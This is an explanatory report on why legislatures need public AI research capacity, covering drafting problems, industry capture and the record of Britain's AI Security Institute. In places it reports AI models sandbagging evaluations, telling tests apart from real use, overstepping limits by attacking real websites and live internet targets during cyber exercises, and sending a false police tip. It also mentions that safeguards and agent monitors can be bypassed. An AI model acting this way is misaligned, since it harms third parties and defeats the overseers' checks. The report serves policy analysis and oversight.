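# Public research capacity in AI as a basis for legislation

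## What is public research capacity in AI, and where does lawmaking need it?

Public research capacity in AI is the staff, money, computers and access that let a state produce or check knowledge about AI. It includes a government laboratory that tests a company's new model for dangerous abilities, a scientist who briefs a parliamentary committee, and a public grant for work on how models fail. It does not include a tax office that buys a chatbot, because the state is then using AI but learning little about it that the supplier did not already know.

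The case for funding public research capacity starts from an information asymmetry, since AI developers know far more about their products than lawmakers do. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of this information stays inside the company. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on building institutions to govern AI, argued that public bodies that can't verify technical claims can end up handing influence over their decisions to others. It concluded only that some in-house technical capacity can be useful. How much capacity a legislature needs, and of what kind, depends on the law it is trying to write.

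### Models, tests and branches of government

General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing code and answering scientific questions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The term is awkward to use in a statute because the models it covers change over time, and a frontier model from three years ago is ordinary now.

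An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might ask it virology questions, have it try to break into a practice computer network, or try to get it to answer requests it is meant to refuse. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before a model is released.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and some laws use it to set thresholds. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training a language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Outsiders often can't make this estimate because they know neither the number of parameters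 nor the number of tokens.

A legislature passes statutes, and an executive (a president or ministers, with their departments) carries them out. A regulator applies a statute to particular companies by asking for documents, inspecting and issuing fines. It can do this because it has statutory powers, meaning powers given by law. A public laboratory without these powers can see only what companies agree to show it.

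### Five forms of capacity

States have built this capacity in several shapes, and each yields something different.

- A testing institute runs evaluations, often before release, and produces test results and better methods of testing. Examples are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, earlier the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI.
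- Advisers to a legislature produce briefings and answers to members' questions. Where they have a permanent body of their own that studies new technology, it is a technology assessment office.
- A research arm attached to an enforcer produces evidence for decisions about particular companies. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, combines the two jobs.
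- Grants and public computers let universities and others do work that companies have no reason to fund, or would rather not see. They produce published findings and trained people. California's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, belongs here; according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a consortium is to develop the framework for it.
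- Shared international reports collect and weigh research that already exists. They give governments with no laboratory of their own a common account of the evidence.

### Public, independent and expert

Arguments about these bodies often conflate three properties, though a body can have one without the others. "Public" refers to who pays for the research, "independent" to who can alter or suppress the result, and "expert" to who can do the work.

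Public research is not always independent, or even open. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but chose not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Governments can also fund a report without controlling its content. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and AISI houses its secretariat, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN processes. Yet the chair and the writers had full discretion over the content. Governments and companies commented on drafts, and the writers decided which comments to adopt. The United Nations sought independence in a different way with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members, according to the United Nations, serve in a personal capacity.

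Expertise without full independence is also common. METR, a nonprofit that tests models it did not build (a third-party evaluator), spent part of autumn 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions. A legislator who reads the assessment gets an expert judgement but can check only part of the reasoning behind it.

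A public body can also lose its independence gradually, without anyone deleting anything from its reports. Capture is the tendency of a public body to adopt the interests or views of the industry it deals with. A body that depends on companies for access, recruits and data is presumably more exposed to capture than most.

### Where a law needs technical facts

Lawmakers need technical facts to decide whether to act, whom to cover, what to require, how to check compliance and when to revise the law. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position*, a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, that governments need expertise to set priorities, turn them into verifiable requirements and enforce those requirements.

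Legislatures deciding whether to act must judge harms that mostly have not happened yet. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature that moves early may entrench a rule that does not work, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, says that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. California responded in 2025 with SB 53, a statute that requires large developers to disclose information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) traces parts of it to the report of a state expert working group. Brookings, a think tank, describes the approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation, which would make the statute partly a research tool.

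Deciding whom a law covers means sorting products by risk, and a mistake at this stage can undo all the later steps. Reuel and colleagues give an example from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software was put in a low-risk category and so escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure contributed to this mistake, as well as the lack of knowledge.

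The effectiveness of a legal duty also depends on the tools available for meeting it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but Reuel and colleagues noted that in 2024 no evaluations existed for a wide range of risks. Without suitable evaluations, companies can either fail to comply or use whatever test is available.

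Checking compliance requires people who can tell a thorough test report from a superficial one. Reuel and colleagues add that a better-informed regulator improves companies' behaviour even when it never opens a case, because companies take the threat of detection more seriously.

Legislatures find revision hardest to plan for, because the best AI systems improve from month to month and major legislation takes years. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public institutions review their arrangements for governing AI quarterly or twice a year, looking each time at incidents, near misses and model updates. Nobody has tested that scheme, and such a short cycle probably suits a regulator's guidance better than a statute. Either way, somebody has to check whether the rules still work, and such checks are rare, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*,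 a United Nations information page.

### One clause, phrase by phrase

Suppose a legislature adopts this sentence:

> Developers of the most capable models must test for dangerous biological capabilities before release and report serious incidents.

It reads clearly enough, and a court could do very little with it.

The term "developers" is hard to define because one company may train a model, another may fine-tune it (adapt it with further training) and a third may build it into a product. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art models. If such people count as developers, the clause applies to university departments. If they do not, fine-tuning can introduce a dangerous capability that nobody has a duty to look for. To decide who counts, a drafter has to know how much each stage changes what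 a model can do.

A law that covers "the most capable models" needs a measure of capability. Training compute is the usual proxy, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold at that level would have missed models that drafters surely meant to cover. Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. It leaves out the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, a serious omission for a clause about biology. A third option is to define coverage by test scores, but someone must then choose the tests, run them and replace them as they become outdated.

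"Must test" leaves open what counts as a test. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer by shortcuts, so a good score may overstate its ability. A score can also understate ability. In experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than they are able to, which researchers call sandbagging. An enforceable rule would have to specify how hard testers must try to draw out a capability, what tools they use, and whether the safeguards are on or off. The clause also attaches no consequence to a bad result, so a developer could test a model, confirm the feared capability, release the model and still comply.

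For "dangerous biological capabilities", the missing fact is a baseline of what people could already do without the model. A model that recites a textbook found in every library adds little danger, so the relevant quantity is marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to that baseline. This is hard to establish even with every incentive to try. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues find that it remains uncertain how much the practical difficulty of laboratory work still holds novices back. A supervised laboratory trial with novices might settle this where a written quiz cannot, but it would cost far more. Governments may also know more than companies here, since they hold most of the knowledge about past weapons programmes.

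A clause that requires something "before release" needs to define the date of release. Bengio and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a model available to others, from deployment, which puts a system into use and can happen entirely inside the company. A model that a developer's staff have used for months may be legally unreleased and still able to do harm. Staged launches make the date harder to fix. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview for "trusted partners" only. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the US government had asked for limited access to allow time for capability assessments. Under the invented clause, a lawyer could argue that the preview was the release, so the assessments came too late.

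Under SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The bill text from the California Legislature exempts these reports from the state's public-records law. The Attorney General enforces the bill's duties through civil penalties. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also means that outside researchers cannot use records requests to study the reports, and that much of what can be learned from them depends on whether the office employs people who understand them.

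Finally, "serious incidents" could mean deaths, near misses, or a model that escapes a test environment and harms no one. In biology, the company may hold the chat logs while the police or a hospital see what happened in the world, so someone has to combine the two to recognize an incident.

### Which gaps have narrowed since 2024

Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technology available at the time. They found that rules on training data, compute, models and outputs called for more than existing tools could do. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) later catalogued the research still needed, including research on whether proposed measures would be effective.

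The institutions have changed most since then. When the position paper appeared, AISI was new and other countries had only announced similar bodies. By January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cited pre-deployment testing by both the British and the American institutes. Reuel and colleagues called the supply of outside evaluators underdeveloped, and METR's work inside Anthropic, even with redactions, would have been hard to imagine then. Disclosure has also improved. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and several jurisdictions now have rules on transparency or incident reporting, though these are too recent to judge their usefulness.

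The scientific gaps have been harder to close. Developers still usually limit what they reveal about training data. Reuel and colleagues worried that nobody could verify whether a large training run was under way. Since then, the amount of computing power used in such a run has become a poorer guide to capability, because developers get more out of later training and out of computing power spent while a model answers. Safeguards on outputs are harder to bypass than they were, but users can still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. There are more tests than in 2024, but models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder.

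Governments still have too few AI experts. Reuel and colleagues cited a 2017 survey in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65% joined companies. The figure is old, and the public institutes have hired since, but *Frontier AI Auditing* still lists building and keeping expertise at scale as a persistent difficulty for most governments.

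## Why not rely on what AI companies tell lawmakers?

The cheapest way for a legislature to learn about AI is to ask the companies that build it. They send experts to hearings, answer letters and publish test results at no charge. The case for paying public researchers as well rests on four premises:

1. AI companies hold many of the facts that decide what a law on AI should require.
2. Their interests differ from the public's, and this affects which facts they pass on and how they present them.
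3. Lawmakers without expertise of their own cannot correct for the slant.
4. Public researchers can supply the missing facts or the missing expertise.

If all of this is true, a legislature that wants to regulate AI well has a reason to fund public research, even if no one is lying. The argument doesn't address other remedies, such as private evaluators or compulsory disclosure, so the case for some independent source of knowledge is stronger than the case for a government laboratory in particular.

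### What companies know that others do not

According to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, academia produced more notable machine-learning models than any other sector each year until 2014. In 2023, companies produced 51, universities 15 and governments two. New AI PhDs were equally likely to choose academia or industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose companies, where a research scientist could earn about three times a professor's salary. Brookings attributes industry's lead to better access to data, computing power and skilled staff.

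The shift is starker among the largest models, of which companies built 11% in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In 2021, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. These figures compare one government with a global industry, but adding the €1 billion that the European Commission planned for the same year barely narrows the gap.

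By 2025 industry accounted for over 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index. The more important recent change is in disclosure. The most capable systems are now the least transparent, as developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. United Nations University, in a commentary on the AI Index, adds training duration to the list and includes releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among these systems. Reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while outside estimates of training compute have kept rising, presumably because developers no longer publish counts for the largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University, which also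 draws on the AI Index.

The companies that build most AI models have a near monopoly on knowledge of how those models are developed and how their own staff use them, but outsiders can also observe AI's effects. Employers know whom they stopped hiring, police forces see fraud, and anyone with an account can test a released product. The premise that companies hold the decisive facts is therefore strong for a law about developing frontier models and much weaker for a law about, say, the use of AI in recruitment.

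### Evidence from drug research

Companies obviously have interests, but it is less obvious that these interests change the findings of the competent scientists they pay. The best measurements of this come from medicine, because companies and public bodies both fund studies of the same kinds of product.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and four colleagues, pooled papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded from other sources. It covered 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At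 the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The four papers available on harms were too few to show a difference in either direction.

The reviewers found that the usual signs of a badly run trial did not explain the gap. Sponsored and non-sponsored studies did equally well on most standard checks, and sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people in the trial unaware of who receives which treatment. The bias must therefore come from elsewhere, and Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the reviewers' possible sources, including the framing of the question, the design of the study, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company can run a trial that passes the standard checks but compares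 its new drug with too low a dose of the old one.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, which seems a little strong, since the review graded the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, in which case some of the difference comes from good judgement.

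Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among 409 industry-sponsored trials, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. Openness about methods made no detectable difference. Results favoured the sponsor in about 90% of trials with a full public protocol and 84% of trials without one.

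It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. AI developers have more freedom than drug companies, since they mostly choose their own tests and do not need a regulator to approve the design. But the direction of the bias is harder to guess. A drug company wants its drug to look effective and safe, whereas an AI company wants its model to look capable to customers and harmless to regulators. It may also gain from alarming claims, if these impress investors or lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A lawmaker who wanted to apply a standard correction to companies' claims would therefore not know in which direction to adjust them.

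### Help for legislators who already agree

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, describe a way that lobbyists can influence legislators without deceiving them. Legislators deal with interested parties every day, and perhaps they can look after themselves. Hall and Deardorff give this view some support, noting that a group's aims are usually plain from its past testimony and reports, and that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress.

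Political scientists had mostly modelled lobbying as either vote-buying or persuasion. Neither model fits the finding that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. Vote-buying also implies strangely low prices. In one estimate that Hall and Deardorff discuss, farm groups increased their contributions by only $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill. Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbying is mainly a subsidy. A legislator cares about several issues and has too little staff time for all of them. A lobbyist specialises in one and can supply analysis, draft amendments, speeches and a count of likely votes. This help makes it easier for the legislator to act on opinions they already hold.

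A hypothetical office has 100 hours of staff time and spends 30 on AI and 70 on everything else. A lobbyist gives it AI research that saves it 20 hours. If the office's priorities stay the same, it can now do 36 hours' worth of work on AI and 84 on other matters, so 14 of the 20 hours saved go to other subjects. Hall and Deardorff think real lobbying is closer to a matching grant, because an office must spend its own time to use the help. If the lobbyist contributes one hour for each hour from the office, the same 30 hours produce 60 hours' worth of work on AI, and the office has a reason to move staff from other subjects to AI.

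Accurate information from companies can therefore still bias a law. A member who wants light rules for AI gets a finished amendment and someone to explain it, while one who wants mandatory testing may have only a general idea and an overworked assistant. Nonprofit groups also subsidise their allies, and Hall and Deardorff expect legislators to welcome them, but richer groups can give more. In this theory, the two sides' experts talk to different legislators, so they may not correct each other. Representation suffers as a result, even though no legislator has acted corruptly.

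The theory describes the US Congress, and Hall and Deardorff offered it partly as a set of hypotheses to test. They also accept that lobbyists try to change minds when a public vote is close and a legislator has no firm view. If they are broadly right, though, a legislature needs public capacity both to spot misleading claims and to do the work of turning any member's idea into a workable clause, no matter who objects.

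### Too much information, and shared assumptions

Legislatures leave much of the technical detail to agencies, so influence over an agency can undo a well-drafted statute. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes what happens when an agency receives more information than it can handle. US law requires agencies to consider every comment on a proposed rule, but sets no limit on the comments' length and no standard for their quality. Companies have good reason to send many detailed objections, because any that the agency fails to answer may later be grounds for a lawsuit. The agency protects itself by writing longer and more technical rules, and smaller groups drop out because they lack the resources to keep up.

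Wagner calls the result information capture and attributes it to "filter failure": nothing in the process makes participants limit their submissions to what the agency needs. Information capture can happen without anyone intending it, even when officials are determined to resist pressure. In one of Wagner's examples, an agency accumulated 105,000 pages of testimony on a single workplace-safety standard and took four years to process the record.

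*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) compared how much industry and public-interest groups took part in 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Law students coded the agency's log of contacts with outside groups and the changes it made between the proposed and final rules. Before publishing a proposal, EPA averaged 84 informal contacts per rule with industry and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Industry then sent 81% of the formal comments, and public-interest groups sent 4%. Of the significant changes that EPA made in response to comments, 83% weakened the rule.

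The last figure calls for some caution because coders often disagreed about how to classify the changes, and the method could not separate large changes from small ones. An agency might also propose a strict rule expecting to relax it. The counts of contacts are more reliable, although EPA had no duty to log the early ones and probably missed some. One fairly innocent reason for the imbalance is that the agency needed the facts. An EPA official told the researcher Cary Coglianese that staff consult industry early to avoid writing ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

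These findings are evidence that hiring experts does not solve the problem by itself. EPA had scientists, engineers, strong statutory powers and a reputation for resisting ordinary capture, and industry still dominated the process. In-house experts are less useful if they spend their days answering company submissions. An AI regulator could end up in much the same position if it collected thousands of pages of documentation from every developer without enough people to read it or any right to insist on short answers.

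Capture can also work through shared assumptions. Officials may come to see a problem as the industry does, without bribes or threats, because they learned the subject from the same people and use the same vocabulary. In AI, for example, if companies design the benchmarks and public staff who used to work at those companies rely on them, those staff may overlook harms that no benchmark covers. This sort of capture is hard to measure, and any official who agrees with a company can be accused of it. But it complicates the fourth premise, because recruiting from industry is the quickest way for a public body to gain expertise and may also bring in the industry's blind spots.

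### The 2021 proposal for governments to measure AI

A more ambitious answer is for governments to gather information themselves, so that they depend less on what others tell them. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposes that governments test AI systems already in use for faults such as bias, track research through publications and benchmarks, and follow who controls talent, computers and data. Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge research centre and Clark at Anthropic, so the idea came partly from inside an AI developer. Governments would repeat these measurements over time so that officials could see changes coming. Outside researchers could do some of the work, but governments would set the aims and keep the core datasets and tools.

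Whittlestone and Clark expected an in-house government operation to suit policy needs better than bought-in research, and to leave the state with skilled people who could advise other departments. Their main example was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its systems in response. The following year NIST, the US standards institute, evaluated more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities. Gender Shades had built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, so public measurement helped outside critics as well as officials.

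They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful systems that governments lacked the tools to deal with. Governments would fall further behind in knowledge, get unpleasant surprises and legislate in a hurry. Private money would pay for measurement schemes that served commercial interests.

Governments have since built part of what Whittlestone and Clark asked for, so later events are not a clear test of the predictions. The British and American institutes also test some models before release, which goes beyond the original plan. But the falling transparency scores suggest that the knowledge gap has widened in some respects, and developers still do much of the measurement of their own models.

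The most outdated part of Whittlestone and Clark's plan is its limit on access. They said that governments should analyse what is commercially available and seek no more information than an ordinary customer could get. This made sense for face recognition in 2021, but many of the facts that matter now concern models that no customer can buy, including what they can do before release and what they have done in testing. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. Reports would not be enough on their own, because benchmarks often miss important capabilities and research on how AI might cause a catastrophe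 is at an early stage.

Public researchers can therefore supply only part of what is missing. They have expertise and can find out a lot about products on the market, but for the rest they need either a company's consent or a statutory power. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how countries turn AI resources into usable capability, points out that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. Tran adds that the evidence must also reach somebody with the authority to change a decision. Even a very good laboratory can fail at that if no minister or committee has to respond to its findings.

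### What candour leaves open

Companies volunteer a lot of information, some of it against their interests. Many publish system cards, which describe how a model was tested and report the results, including bad ones. Kaplan gave lawmakers information about the training compute of Anthropic's 2026 models that outsiders would have struggled to establish. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Legislators worried about AI systems that speed up their own development would badly want that estimate, and only Anthropic could produce it.

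The number could well be right, but it rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Checking it would take the underlying work records, the instructions to the raters and a second set of ratings from someone else. Readers cannot do any of this, and fully trusting Anthropic's honesty doesn't solve the problem, because honest people also make measurement errors, and they make more when nobody can repeat the measurement. METR's later assessment inside the company gave outside experts a closer look, though redactions kept much of the evidence from everyone else.

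Incidents raise a harder problem, because a company can report only what it has noticed. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a model had sent a false tip to a city police force. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic was eventually candid about the incident, but it could not have reported it before detecting it, and detection accounted for part of the delay.

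A legislature can't judge a company's safety by the number of incidents it volunteers, because that number also depends on how many incidents the company detects and what share of those it reports. Suppose two companies have the same number of incidents. One detects half of them and reports 80% of those, while the other detects 80% and reports half of those. Both disclose 40% of their incidents, so their public records look identical, even though the first misses more incidents and the second withholds more of what it finds. A third company that didn't look for incidents and reported none would have the best record. To tell these companies apart, someone has to inspect the monitoring itself or find incidents independently.

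Companies may also disclose less voluntarily when disclosure would hurt their business. They probably withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes more because of competition than to mislead legislators, but legislators lack the information either way. A law that relies on a particular disclosure needs to require it, and someone then has to judge whether a company has complied properly.

Expert readers can do part of that work, such as noticing that a test was too easy or that a conclusion goes beyond its data. But the drug research suggests a limit. Lundh and colleagues found the effect of sponsorship by comparing company-sponsored trials with trials funded by others, and the standard checks on individual studies did not account for it. Like a medical reviewer who has only company trials, a legislature's excellent advisers with only company test results could judge whether each report was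 well done, but they would have great difficulty telling whether the results as a whole were biased.

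## What has Britain's AI Security Institute cost, found and changed?

AISI gives the British government test results that do not come from AI companies' staff. It costs about £66 million a year and has tested many of the leading models since 2023. Its testing depends on developers' agreement because no British statute requires them to give it access to their models.

### From taskforce to institute

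The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and three leaders of the industry it tests: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls them saying that the pace of development surprised even them. Also in 2023, the government set up a taskforce chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, with an initial £100 million. Sunak announced the permanent institute that November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

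In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It could still study AI systems that escape human control. Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

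Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of the government. The minister for AI now attends Cabinet.

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) put its budget at £66 million per financial year, with priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion and a separate sum for grants. In October HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, enough for nearly two more years at £66 million a year. The November Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Only part of that money is for research, so not all of it is for AISI.

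### Staff and access

AISI competes for researchers with the companies it tests. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but low for a frontier AI company. It can also offer researchers work on unreleased models, and its founders designed it to run "like a startup". Its technical staff grew from more than 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 in May 2026.

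Many of the institute's senior staff come from industry. In mid-2026 the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser and had earlier led OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Adam Beaumont, then the interim director, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

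The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through a series of agreements, which are recorded in its *Updates on AISI's work*. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, AISI described voluntary work with both companies on model security. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and reached an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026.

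These agreements give AISI access that ordinary customers don't get. Its testers have run OpenAI's models with the cyber safeguards switched off, which shows what a model attempts when nothing blocks it. They have also attacked the monitoring systems that companies use to watch their own AI agents. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal would not have allowed either kind of test, because it limited governments to what a customer could see.

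But a company can refuse to give AISI access to its models. In June 2026 a government spokesperson told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few months later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and an opposition leader raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 25 September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from the institute, and that Anthropic had now refused it access twice within a month.

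The reports were at least incomplete about OpenAI. Three days later, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra it had run before the model's public release. AISI can apparently keep access to one company's models while losing access to another's, and the British government can't compel either company to grant access.

### What the tests found

AISI's broadest publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, drew together two years of tests. On cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, models succeeded about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Safeguards had improved unevenly. Testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but getting past one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort as it did for another model released six months earlier. A legislator who saw only one of these two findings might misjudge how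 well safeguards work.

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, a rate that would nearly triple it in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by nearly six in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even that faster trend. AISI did not know whether the two models marked a one-off jump or a new trend.

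In another study, the AI Security Institute compared closed models, which users reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It gave each model 70 short cyber tasks and five attempts at each task. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A law that controls access to a dangerous capability in closed models may therefore work for only a few months before the same capability is available for download.

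The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour before its release. Several AI systems had recently attacked real targets when told only to complete a cyber exercise. In the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole exercise, including the outside world, so no action could do harm. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A simulation can't establish how often this would happen in ordinary use, particularly with the safeguards on, but it is a fair way to compare models.

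In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI published an account and later changed its security. A public laboratory that tests dangerous capabilities can evidently cause some of the harm it studies, so it needs outside scrutiny too.

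The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest test, which came in December. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review. Most cyber exercises contain a planted weakness, so a solution is guaranteed to exist, but the builders of Zero Energy planted none. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in, again with safeguards disabled.

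### Why cheap tests understate what models can do

An AI agent works by writing commands, reading the results and trying again. Each step uses tokens, and testers must decide how many to allow before an attempt counts as a failure. The AI Security Institute (AISI) usually set the limit at 2.5 million tokens for its short cyber tasks. In July 2026 it published a briefing on the effects of raising this limit, based on runs with high limits in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare.

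The starting point is a pattern that AISI had found in March with the security company Irregular. Each time the testers doubled the token budget, the success rate on cyber tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points. If a model succeeds at rate s₀ with budget T₀, its rate with a larger budget T is roughly

s(T) = s₀ + b × log₂(T / T₀),

where b is the gain from one doubling. The rule can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate exceeds 100%, and the AI Security Institute warned that its samples were too small to fix the curves precisely.

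Suppose a new model solves 30% of tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and gains six percentage points each time the budget doubles. After four doublings, at 40 million tokens, it solves 54%. Each attempt now costs the tester up to 16 times as much, and almost half of the tasks the model can solve were unsolved in the first test.

The low limit also makes progress over time look slower than it is, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. If an older model solves 24% at the low limit and gains three points each time the limit doubles, it trails the newer model by six points at 2.5 million tokens and by 18 points at 40 million.

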